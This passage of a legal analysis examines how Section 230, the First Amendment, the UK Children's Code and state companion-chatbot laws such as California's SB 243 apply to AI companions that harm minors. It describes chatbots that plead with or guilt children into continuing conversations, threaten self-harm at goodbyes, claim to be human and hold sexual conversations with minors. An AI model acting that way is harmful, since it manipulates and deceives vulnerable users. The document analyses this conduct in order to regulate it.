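Suppose an adult publishes a character called Damien on a companion app and describes him as a possessive boyfriend who can't cope with being alone. A 14-year-old girl talks to Damien for weeks. Whenever she tries to leave, he threatens to hurt himself, and she stops sleeping. The app's company is both a host and an author. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) examines X in a similar position, when its users post fake videos and then ask Grok whether the videos are real.

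Section 230 should protect the company against a claim that it ought to have deleted the persona description, because the adult wrote it. The same applies to an opening line that the adult wrote and the app displays unchanged. The company could lose this protection if it helped make the description harmful, for instance by offering "possessive" in a menu of traits for characters that children can use, or if it worked closely with the people who write such characters. In a case about an app store for car software, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, denied protection to a company that had allegedly recruited and collaborated with makers of illegal emissions software (*A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

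Whether Section 230 covers recommending Damien to the girl is a harder question. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child. But the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court have protected recommendation algorithms, so the girl's chances on this point would depend on where her family sued.

The company will say that Damien's possessiveness came from the adult who wrote his description. But the adult didn't write the threats in the model's replies, choose when to make them or know that the girl existed. Under *Roommates.com*, a court would ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the replies unlawful. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, it did, because its model turned a short description into specific threats. The company would have a stronger position if the adult had written that Damien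 should threaten self-harm at every goodbye and the model had only followed that instruction.

A company that rents its app's model from another company might claim that the model's developer provided the replies. GZERO Media notes that courts have not yet decided how Section 230 treats such companies. A company that writes the app's standing instructions and chooses its filters would still find it hard to deny partial responsibility.

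The family could argue that the app should have checked the girl's age, kept romantic characters away from children or detected the threats. *Lemmon* and the Massachusetts decision support such claims because they concern the company's own conduct. However, in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit barred a similar claim against a dating app that matched adults with children, because other people's communications had caused the harm. That objection would be strong if the girl's family blamed Damien's description, but it is much weaker if they blame the model's replies, because no other person was talking to her.

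The family should therefore base its case on the replies and the missing safeguards rather than on the adult's description. A legislature should make the same choice, because a rule on what a model may say to a child is fairly safe from a Section 230 challenge, while a duty to delete user-written characters looks much like California's deepfake law.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every tort claim in *Garcia*. Courts had used it to dismiss claims that films, songs and games had caused violence or suicide, and the company said that conversations with a chatbot deserved the same protection. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together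 by an LLM" are speech (Brittain 2025, Reuters).

The judge left open whether the output was speech. The company could have raised the argument again after both sides had gathered evidence, but the case settled first. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, had urged the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE argued that the Constitution protects AI output just as it protects expression people create with any other tool.

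*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, makes the fuller case against the ruling. Conway had relied on a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a platform expresses anything when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. AEI replies that Barrett was discussing how platforms select other people's posts, while a chatbot produces new words. It considers *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) a better precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and that a player's influence on the story does not change this.

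AEI is also right that the case concerned users' rights more than the company's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had rights. That mail had human authors, while nobody at Character.AI intended or even read the messages to Sewell Setzer, but this difference is not enough to show that generated text isn't speech. If generated text were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and few judges would accept that.

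The First Amendment does not block every claim about speech. People can sue for fraud and defamation, even though both consist of words. A Kentucky judge let the state's case against TikTok proceed in 2026 partly because the amendment does not protect "false or misleading commercial speech", according to WKMS (2026). A family could use the same argument against a company that advertised a companion as safe for children. The family could also sue over the lack of age checks, since omitting them is not expression.

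A claim about the character's replies is harder to make. The family could argue that a character's plea to stay is misleading commercial speech, because the character isn't lonely and the company profits from longer use. But courts usually limit that category to advertising and other speech that proposes a sale, and a user who knows she is talking to software may not be misled. Negligence claims over conversations between a character and a child may require courts to decide how much the First Amendment protects harmful but lawful speech.

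The two federal defenses are in tension because a company's Section 230 argument is stronger if it says a user provided the reply, while calling the reply its own expression helps its First Amendment argument. The company can still plead both, because the First Amendment also protects people who publish others' words. But Crowell & Moring warned in a second article that a company could lose both protections for a feature that generates new content.

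The next ruling could come in the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. A widow has told the federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. However, instructions for an attack are very different from a character's goodbye, so a win for her would give a companion company little guidance on retention messages.

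### How the First Amendment limits codes and statutes

When a legislature restricts speech because of what it says, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible, and most such laws fail. Courts are more lenient toward laws that apply regardless of the message, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. They are even more lenient toward rules that require a business to disclose an uncontroversial fact about its product.

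California modeled its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 on the UK's Children's Code. The Act required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. In the court's view, it forced companies to give opinions on what might harm children and pushed them to censor that content.

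The Ninth Circuit sent the rest of the Act back to the trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, for closer analysis. In March 2025 she blocked the whole Act, partly because it covered services based on whether their content was likely to attract children. California appealed. A law that covers every companion chatbot, whatever its characters talk about, would be less exposed to that objection.

The Act also restricted dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The Ninth Circuit said in 2024 that it was unclear whether a dark pattern is protected speech. This matters a great deal for retention messages, because they are dark patterns made entirely of words and so are harder to describe as conduct than a hidden cancel button.

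California has done better in court with SB 976, which requires a parent's consent before platforms can show minors personalized feeds or send them notifications at certain hours. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand but blocked a rule that hid like counts, because it singled out one kind of message. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges to the feed restrictions.

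On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block those restrictions. He compared a feed to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and found that it did not express the platforms' own views. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that he later refused to suspend the law while the companies appeal.

The ruling supports limits on when an app may notify a child, but it offers little support for limits on what a character says. A companion chatbot writes sentences addressed to one person, and these look far more like speech than a feed's ranking of existing posts does.

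### Which limits are safest

A short notice that the character is software is the safest limit, because nobody disputes that fact. A warning that companions cause loneliness would be riskier, because the trials have produced conflicting results and the company could object to being made to endorse a contested claim.

Laws that require age checks for sexual material are fairly safe from First Amendment challenges. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on pornographic websites, even though it burdens adults. A state could rely on that decision to keep minors out of sexual role-play. It would have a harder time defending an age check for all companion chat, most of which is lawful for children to read.

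Limits on content are the least likely to survive a legal challenge, though some are much stronger than others. States may keep sexual material from minors if it is obscene by the standards for their age, but a ban on all "romantic" conversation would go well beyond that. Even a ban on encouraging suicide needs careful wording. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on assisting suicide but struck down the parts of the law that prohibited advising or encouraging it. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. A state might defend a narrower rule for chatbots that talk to children, but it could not assume that courts would uphold the rule just because it concerns suicide.

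| Limit | Risk from Section 230 | Risk from the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the character is software | Low | Low |
| Age check for sexual role-play | Low | Fairly low |
| Age check for all companion chat | Low | Considerable |
| No notifications to minors at night | Low | Fairly low, if the rule ignores what the notifications say |
| No sexual role-play with minors | Low for the model's replies | Low for material obscene for minors, higher beyond that |
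| No manipulative replies to a minor's goodbye | Low | Considerable, because the rule identifies replies by their message |
| Removal of harmful characters that users wrote | High | High, unless the characters are themselves unlawful |

The ratings are judgments about unsettled law. The low Section 230 ratings are based on the assumption that courts will treat a model's replies as the company's own information.

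The First Amendment changes which form of the limit on retention messages looks best. Under the performance standard suggested earlier, coders classify replies by their content, so a court that treats chatbot output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. The design standard is no safer, because its list of approved closing sentences dictates the chatbot's words.

A legislature could instead require an "end chat" button that closes the conversation at once and stops all messages from the character until the user returns. The rule would apply equally to a threat, a joke and a kind goodnight, so the state could defend it as a control over the product. It would not protect a child who types "goodnight" without pressing the button, and that child may need the most help leaving. To protect her too, the legislature could also ban manipulative replies, but in a separate provision so that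 the button requirement survives if a court strikes down the ban.

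## Applying the UK Children's Code to a chatbot

The Children's Code has been in force in the UK since September 2020, though American judges have blocked California's version. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, wrote the Code's 15 standards largely with games, video and social media in mind. They also matter for companion apps because a child who talks to a character every night gives the company a great deal of personal data.

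### What force the Code has

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the Code. Under section 127, a company does not break the law just by ignoring one of the Code's standards. But the ICO must take the Code into account when it decides whether a company has broken data protection law, and courts must do the same wherever a standard is relevant.

The Code is based mainly on the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation. It requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent, and to use the data fairly. The ICO warns in *At a glance*, its introduction to the Code, that companies that depart from the standards will find it harder to show that they used data fairly. The ICO can order changes and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an app the size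 of Character.AI, 4% of turnover would be about $2.5 million, so the maximum fine would be £17.5 million.

Companies can choose how to meet the standards, and the ICO is more likely to give a company time to improve if the company has a well-documented case for its approach.

### Which apps it covers

The Code covers online services that use personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children" (anyone under 18), even if the company designed the service for adults. Ofcom found that eight in ten British children use chatbots, so the company behind a popular general assistant would struggle to claim that the Code doesn't apply. That figure covers chatbots of every kind, so the company behind a small companion app would need evidence about its own users.

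The 2018 Act excludes "preventive or counselling services" from the Code. An app sold as mental health support might rely on this exclusion, but one that offers friendship and sometimes discusses anxiety probably could not. The UK GDPR would apply to both.

Since February 5, 2026, companies have also had a binding duty to children under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the UK GDPR's rules on design. A company whose online service children are likely to use must take account of three "higher protection matters". A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* lists them:

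- how the service can best protect and support children
- the fact that children may understand less about the risks of data use and about their rights
- the fact that children's needs differ by age and stage of development

The ICO considers that a company following the Code will probably satisfy this duty. The duty gives the regulator a stronger legal basis than the Code alone, although a company can "take account" of something and still decide against the child.

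### Ages and impact assessments

The Code's first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design. If a companion app's team found that one version of a character kept teenagers talking longer than another, they would have to ask whether the extra time was good for the teenagers before choosing it. The company may still pursue profit, but its reasons for a design must take the child into account.

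The second standard requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what a company does with data, who this could harm and how the company will reduce the risk. The company behind a companion app would need to assess the app's memory, its notifications and any use of children's conversations to train models.

A company must also be as certain of its users' ages as the risks require. In *Age appropriate application*, the ICO lets a company that is less certain choose between reducing the risks, improving its age checks and applying the standards to all users. A self-declared birthdate would be too weak a check for an app that stores intimate confessions. The company could avoid an age check for long-term memory by switching it off for everyone, but many adults would lose a feature they value.

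### Memory and profiling

*Age appropriate design*, the full text of the Code, sets standards on default settings and data minimization. Privacy settings must be high by default, and a company may keep only the data it needs for the parts of the service that a child is actively and knowingly using. A child knows that the character reads her messages, but she probably does not know that the company may train later models on them. The app would therefore have to leave long-term memory off until she turned it on, delete old conversations, and keep children's chats out of training unless the company could justify using them.

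Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behavior. A chatbot that infers from a month of messages that a girl is lonely on Sunday evenings is profiling her, though storing her dog's name hardly counts. In *Profiling*, the ICO says that companies should switch profiling features off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. They should also offer a separate setting for each purpose, and "providing a personalised service" is too vague to count as a purpose.

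A company does not have to offer a setting for profiling that is essential to its core service. The ICO interprets this exception narrowly, as covering cases where nothing would remain of the service without the profiling. A character without long-term memory can still hold a conversation. Companion companies will say that memory is essential to companionship, but in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, it made little difference to people's attachment. Long-term memory should therefore be optional for children.

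Safety features that rely on profiling can stay on by default, because the ICO's *Profiling for content delivery and service personalisation* lists safeguarding duties among the compelling reasons for default profiling. An app could look for signs of suicidal intent in a child's messages while keeping profiling meant to lengthen the child's sessions switched off.

### Retention messages under the Code

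The nudge standard covers only designs that lead children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy, so it doesn't cover retention messages that do neither. It would forbid a character to say, "I'd feel so much closer to you if you let me remember our chats." The ICO's consultation draft, which Reset Tech has republished, also told companies not to nudge children to "extend their use", but the final version omits those words.

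The standard *Detrimental use of data* is more helpful. In it, the ICO tells companies to offer the option to continue "neutrally without suggesting that children will lose out if they don't". The curiosity hook in the Harvard experiments ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") plainly conflicts with that advice. The ICO also recommends pause buttons and says data-driven features that make it hard for children to leave are likely to breach the UK GDPR's fairness principle.

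This standard requires less proof of harm than an American lawsuit. The UK's Chief Medical Officers have advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features. The ICO relies on that advice, so it does not have to show that retention messages have injured a child. But the ICO assesses companies against the headline of each standard, and this one's headline concerns the use of children's data. A company could argue that a retention message made without any stored data falls outside the standard.

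### A sample impact assessment

Suppose an app stores what a 14-year-old tells a character and uses it to choose replies and notifications that will keep her talking. The app and the answers below are invented.

| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| What data does the feature use? | Messages, times of use and inferences such as "lonely in the evening" |
| What is it for? | Longer sessions. Remembering earlier chats for continuity is a separate purpose and needs its own assessment |
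| Is it necessary? | No. The character can talk to the child without it |
| What could go wrong? | The child could lose sleep, feel guilty about leaving or come to depend on the character |
| How likely is that? | Unknown, because researchers have tested such messages only on adults. Treat the risk as high |
| Whom should the company consult? | Teenagers and parents, before launch |
| What will the company change? | Memory is off by default, with buttons to view and delete it. The app ignores stored confidences once a child says goodbye and sends no notifications prompted by her absence. Suicide detection runs separately |
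| How will it check? | Simulate 1,000 goodbyes from test accounts with several weeks of history, once with memory on and once with it off, and compare the rates of retention messages |
| What risk remains? | The model may still plead with a child to stay without using memory |
| Decision | Do not use children's data to prolong sessions. Offer memory for continuity only if the test shows that it does not increase retention messages |

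A company that assessed this feature honestly would rule it out, because the feature's purpose creates the risk. A less honest company would list the purpose as "personalization" and find much less risk, so the ICO should compare the assessment with the company's internal measures of success. If a high risk remained after the changes, the company would have to consult the ICO before launching.

### Whether the Code already covers AI harms

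The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, argues that the Children's Code applies to chatbots. *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* describes AI services that profile and manipulate children and encourage emotional dependence. The charity believes companies would have to stop these practices if the ICO enforced all 15 of the Code's standards. Its argument is stronger for some behaviors than for others.

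| Behavior | Does the Code cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The app notifies a child because she has been away for a day | Yes | The ICO lists notifications that respond to inactivity among possible harms |
| A character uses a remembered family secret to stop her leaving | Yes | The company uses her data against her interests |
| The company trains its model on children's chats | Yes, unless it can justify doing so | The child did not knowingly take part in the training |
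| A character gives every user the same plea to stay | Doubtful | The plea needs no stored data |
| A character has a sexual conversation with a child | Partly | The ICO treats pornography as harmful, but chiefly where a company uses profiling to choose what a child sees |
| A character claims to be human | Hardly | The lie does not depend on the child's data |

Chatbots that claim to be human are easy to find. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, reports asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One Character.AI character laughed and answered, "Yes, I am."

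5Rights could reply that every message a child types is personal data, so a company processes the child's data whenever its model answers. The ICO does hold companies responsible, in its profiling standard, for the content they serve to children based on the children's data. This is a reasonable legal argument, but it would make the ICO the judge of every sentence a chatbot writes to a child. The ICO states in the Code that it "does not regulate content", and regulating content in Britain is largely Ofcom's job under the Online Safety Act.

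5Rights is therefore right about memory, personalization and notifications, but it overstates how far the Code limits what characters say. In *Five years of the Children's Code*, the charity also asks the government to put the Code into primary legislation, which suggests that it too finds the present legal basis weak.

### The Reddit and Imgur fines

The ICO fined Reddit £14,472,500 in February 2026, the regulator's biggest recent penalty for misusing children's data. Earlier that month, it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. In both cases, the ICO found that the company lacked effective age checks and a lawful basis for using the data of children under 13, and had not assessed the risks to children.

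Reddit's terms barred children under 13, and the company argued that it could rely on its contract with users. Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers* explains that the ICO disagreed because Reddit had made no offer to children under 13, so they had nothing to accept. A companion app that calls itself adults-only but lets in anyone who types an early enough birth year could face the same objection. The ICO also rejected content moderation as a substitute because moderators usually act after a child could have seen the material.

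Reddit has appealed to a tribunal, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026). Even if the fine is upheld, it offers little guidance on manipulative design. The ICO found breaches of the UK GDPR's rules on lawful use, parental consent and impact assessments, and neither fine was for features that keep children online too long. The easiest case to bring against a companion app would likewise concern missing paperwork and weak age checks.

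The ICO was also slow. It identified Reddit as a possible risk in 2021 but did not send it provisional findings until July 2025, the same month Reddit introduced age checks. Between the 2021 review and the fine, Character.AI launched, grew to millions of users and began closing open-ended chat to under-18s.

### What platforms changed

The best figures on the Code's effects come from the ICO. Its *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim review, covers a program that began in April 2024 and examined 34 social media and video platforms. The ICO contacted 32 platforms, and eight changed their practices, for example by making children's accounts private, no longer collecting precise locations or restricting targeted advertising. The ICO estimates that these changes reached at least 747,000 British children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group. This is an estimate of how many children used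 the platforms, and the review had no evidence yet of how the changes affected them.

The ICO dealt with seven platforms over their recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, and none changed anything. It invited two of them to take part in voluntary audits, and both declined. It has since opened an investigation into TikTok. Of the systems in the review, a recommender that learns which videos keep a child watching is the closest to a companion chatbot that learns how to keep a child talking. The ICO got companies to change settings that anyone can inspect, but it made no such progress with personalization that users can't see.

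The ICO deserves more credit for some changes than for others. Its economists relied partly on the judgment of the staff who ran the program, and they interviewed only three platforms.

- Dailymotion said that it would have acted later and differently without the ICO, which had suggested simple fixes it had not thought of.
- X said that it would have changed its advertising to minors anyway, to match its global policy. It could not say whether it would have ended precise location sharing.
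- Yubo removed advertising for children, which the Code does not require, but said that regulators' expectations helped it to act faster.

The ICO was less careful in its publicity. In *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026), it lists X's decision to stop showing advertisements to minors as a "direct result" of its intervention. The 11.7 million in the title is roughly the number of British children with internet access at home, and nearly 16 times the interim review's estimate.

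Research also suggests that the Code has had some effect. Steve Wood studied platform changes for the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics (LSE). According to 5Rights, he found that regulation was changing how platforms protect children, but that some companies were replacing automatic protections with tools that parents or children have to switch on. The study is not entirely independent, because Wood is a former ICO deputy commissioner and 5Rights runs the centre jointly with LSE. In 2025, privacy regulators from around the world tested almost 900 websites and apps that children use and got past the age checks on 72% of them, Addleshaw Goddard reports. Their sweep was not specific to the UK and had no earlier baseline, so it does not measure the Code's effect.

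The Code probably sped up several privacy changes that global companies were already under pressure to make. There is no good evidence that it has made any service less effective at holding a child's attention.

### Action against chatbots

The ICO has investigated chatbots but does not appear to have fined a company over how a companion treats children. Its most relevant case concerned My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Reuters' *Snapchat's AI chatbot may pose privacy risk to children, says UK watchdog* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks to children, and raised the possibility of banning My AI in the UK. An update to BABL AI's *UK’s ICO Issues Notice Against Snapchat’s AI Chatbot* (2023) notes that the ICO later closed the case without enforcement, after Snap revised its assessment and added safeguards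 for teenagers. The threat of a ban evidently led Snap to assess the risks properly, but the case set no limit on what My AI could write to a child.

In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into X and its sister company xAI after reports that people had used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children. The data protection case is strong because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, but it will not settle what a chatbot playing a fictional character may say to a teenager. Ofcom's investigation of Novi and the Italian data protection authority's action against Replika dealt more directly with companion apps than anything the ICO has done.

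The ICO is showing more interest in chatbot memory, though. *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that the ICO was looking at how chatbots gather and use individuals' data over time. In October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It is also writing a statutory code on AI, which will cover children's data. A&O Shearman expects the ICO to revise the Children's Code later.

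The revision could restore the ban on nudging children to "extend their use". The 2018 Act allows this, because it lets the ICO set whatever design standards it considers desirable in children's best interests, provided that the service uses personal data. A restored ban would make it clear to developers that a character should let a child end the chat when the child says goodnight. To punish a company for ignoring the ban, however, the ICO would still have to prove a breach of data protection law, which would remain difficult if the character relied only on the child's word "goodnight".

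## Writing a law that names companion chatbots

A legislature that regulates companion chatbots directly can limit what a character says to a child, even if the company stores none of the child's data. The best-known law of this kind is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law is slightly older, and Washington's takes effect in January 2027. The UK government has powers to make similar rules but has not yet used them on chatbots.

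### Defining a companion chatbot

SB 243 covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "capable" makes the company's intentions irrelevant. The law firm ZwillGen therefore concludes in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that many general-purpose models probably count. ChatGPT, for example, can console a user about a breakup and ask about it days later, although OpenAI sells it mainly as an assistant.

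The statute excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

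A general assistant can't rely on the first exclusion, because people use it for more than productivity. The game exclusion is also easy to lose. To keep it, a studio that uses a language model for a shopkeeper's dialogue in a fantasy game must make sure that no player can get the shopkeeper to talk about depression.

New York's law, S-3008C, took effect in November 2025. Its definition also refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and to start conversations unprompted, which makes it slightly narrower than California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). A company might escape the law by switching memory off, but its characters could still beg users to stay, so memory is a poor test of companionship. The definition in Washington's HB 2225 is close to California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington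 Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A broad definition does far more damage when a law requires companies to keep children out than when it only requires them to show a notice. In 2025, California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. No maker of a language model could guarantee that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could lead to a total ban.

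### Who counts as a minor

SB 243's extra duties toward minors apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is under 18, and the statute does not require operators to check. A company that never asks about age will therefore have fewer duties, which is a bad incentive. This matters for companies like Character.AI, which according to the attorneys general had probably classified many minors as adults.

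Another California law, AB 1043, due to start in January 2027, will make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know a user was a child. Operating systems and app stores will have to collect users' ages and tell apps which of four age ranges a user falls into. ZwillGen explains that a developer must treat this signal as its main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong. But developers seem to have to request the signal only for downloaded apps, so a child who opens the same chatbot in a browser may remain unidentified.

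A conversation can reveal a user's age. A girl who writes "I hate ninth grade" has revealed roughly how old she is, but perhaps no employee ever reads the message. SB 243 does not settle whether the company then "knows" her age. A legislature could specify that a user's clear statement of her age counts as knowledge, but companies would then have to scan private conversations for such statements.

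DSIT distinguishes three methods of age assurance. Verification relies on evidence such as a passport, estimation on techniques such as facial analysis, and inference on the user's behavior or account data. Estimation and inference both misclassify some adults as well as some children. Suppose an app has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 users under 18, and its check misjudges 5% of each group. Then 5,000 minors pass as adults, while 45,000 adults are classed as minors and must produce a document or accept the children's version. Almost a third of the accounts flagged as underage belong to adults. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of any service with far more adults than children.

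Critics object that age checks put privacy at risk. Iptegrity's *UK to have children's social media ban by summer 2027* warns that passport checks, biometrics and behavioral tracking all carry security risks. The risk is worse for a companion app than for most services, because a leak could link a person's name to sexual or suicidal conversations. In response, DSIT supports reusable checks that confirm only that someone is above an age threshold. A separate company could do the checking, so the companion app would never see the passport. This is a good answer to the danger of a leak from the app, though the checking company still has to protect what it collects.

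Children also evade checks. DSIT cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted doing so. Entering a false birthdate was the most common method (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds), followed by borrowing someone else's account (9%). Any check stronger than a typed birthdate would prevent the first method, but most systems will classify a teenager who uses her mother's account as an adult.

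### Which behaviors to limit

Some of SB 243's duties apply to all users. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, warn that companions may not suit some minors, and maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

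If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. Few users will see this reminder, since the average visit to a companion platform lasts minutes. The statute applies it to "continuing" interactions but does not say whether a pause in the conversation resets the three-hour period.

SB 243's rule on sexual content is narrower than its supporters may assume. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A chatbot could describe a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old user in words, without telling her to do anything, and the operator could argue that it had complied. The law therefore largely omits the limit with the widest public support.

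SB 243 doesn't ban retention messages either, though a draft would have restricted them. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyzed a version from July 2025 under which operators had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The draft also targeted rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals. Neither limit is in the enacted law. The wording on engagement was too broad, since a detective character who asks "Where were you on Tuesday?" is encouraging a response. A drafter could instead write:

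> An operator shall take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from pressing a minor to continue a conversation that the minor has tried to end. This does not apply to an offer of help to a minor who has shown signs of suicidal intent.

Washington comes closer to this. Its law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the examples of building romantic bonds and soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A character that makes a 13-year-old feel guilty for leaving fits the general phrase well, but the curiosity hook from the Harvard experiments fits it less obviously. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, warns companies that borderline techniques become riskier when a chatbot repeats them over a long relationship. But the more clearly such a rule singles out particular messages,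 the more exposed it is to the First Amendment challenges described earlier.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, S-3008C | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since November 2025 | From January 2027 |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours, for known minors | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | Every three hours, and every hour for minors |
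| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol with crisis referrals | Reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm | Crisis protocol |
| Pressure to keep talking | No rule | No rule | Restricted for minors |
| Who enforces | Injured people | State attorney general | Injured people and the attorney general, under consumer law |

California has since added requirements beyond those in SB 243. In September 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The new laws also penalize technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

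### What companies must report

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, since an app that never looks for suicidal messages would report zero. Suppose two apps each have 2,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. One app detects 90% of them and reports 1,800 referrals, and the other detects 10% and reports 200. A reader of the published data could easily conclude that the second app has fewer users in crisis.

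The July draft required a more revealing figure, which was how often the chatbot itself had brought up suicide. It also required regular independent audits. The legislature removed both requirements before passing the law. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the decision to drop the audits as a sign that lawmakers still prefer disclosure and protocols to closer oversight.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation but defines neither term. ZwillGen suggests that simple keyword filters will not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that better detection means more analysis of intimate messages, and it may also mean keeping them for longer. A legislature could get more useful figures and intrude less on privacy by making every operator run its detector on the same set of invented conversations and publish how many crises it missed.

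### Who may sue, and for how much

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law names no regulator to enforce its duties.

The Judiciary Committee analyzed the July draft, which had the same wording on this point, and explained that a missing notice alone would not be enough for a lawsuit. The user would need a concrete injury, such as a worsened mental health condition. The committee assumed that actual damages would then almost always exceed $1,000. ZwillGen emphasizes that plaintiffs need not prove a financial loss and that damages could add up over repeated interactions. Both can be right, because the total depends on what counts as one violation, which SB 243 does not define.

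Suppose a company knows that a user is 15 and never sends her break reminders. She chats for seven hours nonstop on each of 52 days. The company should have reminded her twice in every conversation, after three hours and after six. She proves that the missing reminders made her anxiety worse and that treatment cost $20,000. The last column shows the figures if 500 users prove the same injury.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Statutory amount | What she receives | Total for 500 such users |
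|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having no reminder system for her | 1 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Each conversation without reminders | 52 | $52,000 | $52,000 | $26 million |
| Each missing reminder | 104 | $104,000 | $104,000 | $52 million |

The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was just over $32 million, so the choice between the last two readings could decide whether a company of that size survives. The text somewhat supports counting each missing reminder, because the duty recurs every three hours. Plaintiffs will still struggle to prove causation, since the company will argue that a teenager who had talked for three hours would have dismissed the reminder.

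The formula can also impose the largest penalty for a less serious failure. Failing to maintain a suicide protocol might count as a single violation, while the missing pop-ups count as 104. Actual damages would correct this after a death, but might not after a less serious crisis. A better statute would count violations per user per day and set a higher minimum for the duties that matter most.

Washington treats a breach of its law as an unfair or deceptive act. Mondaq reports that injured users can recover actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, subject to a cap of $25,000. However, Washington's consumer protection act usually compensates injuries to business or property, not personal injuries, so a parent could probably recover subscription fees more easily than damages for a child's depression. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a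 day, so enforcement does not depend on a family finding a lawyer or proving an injury.

### Other states and Congress

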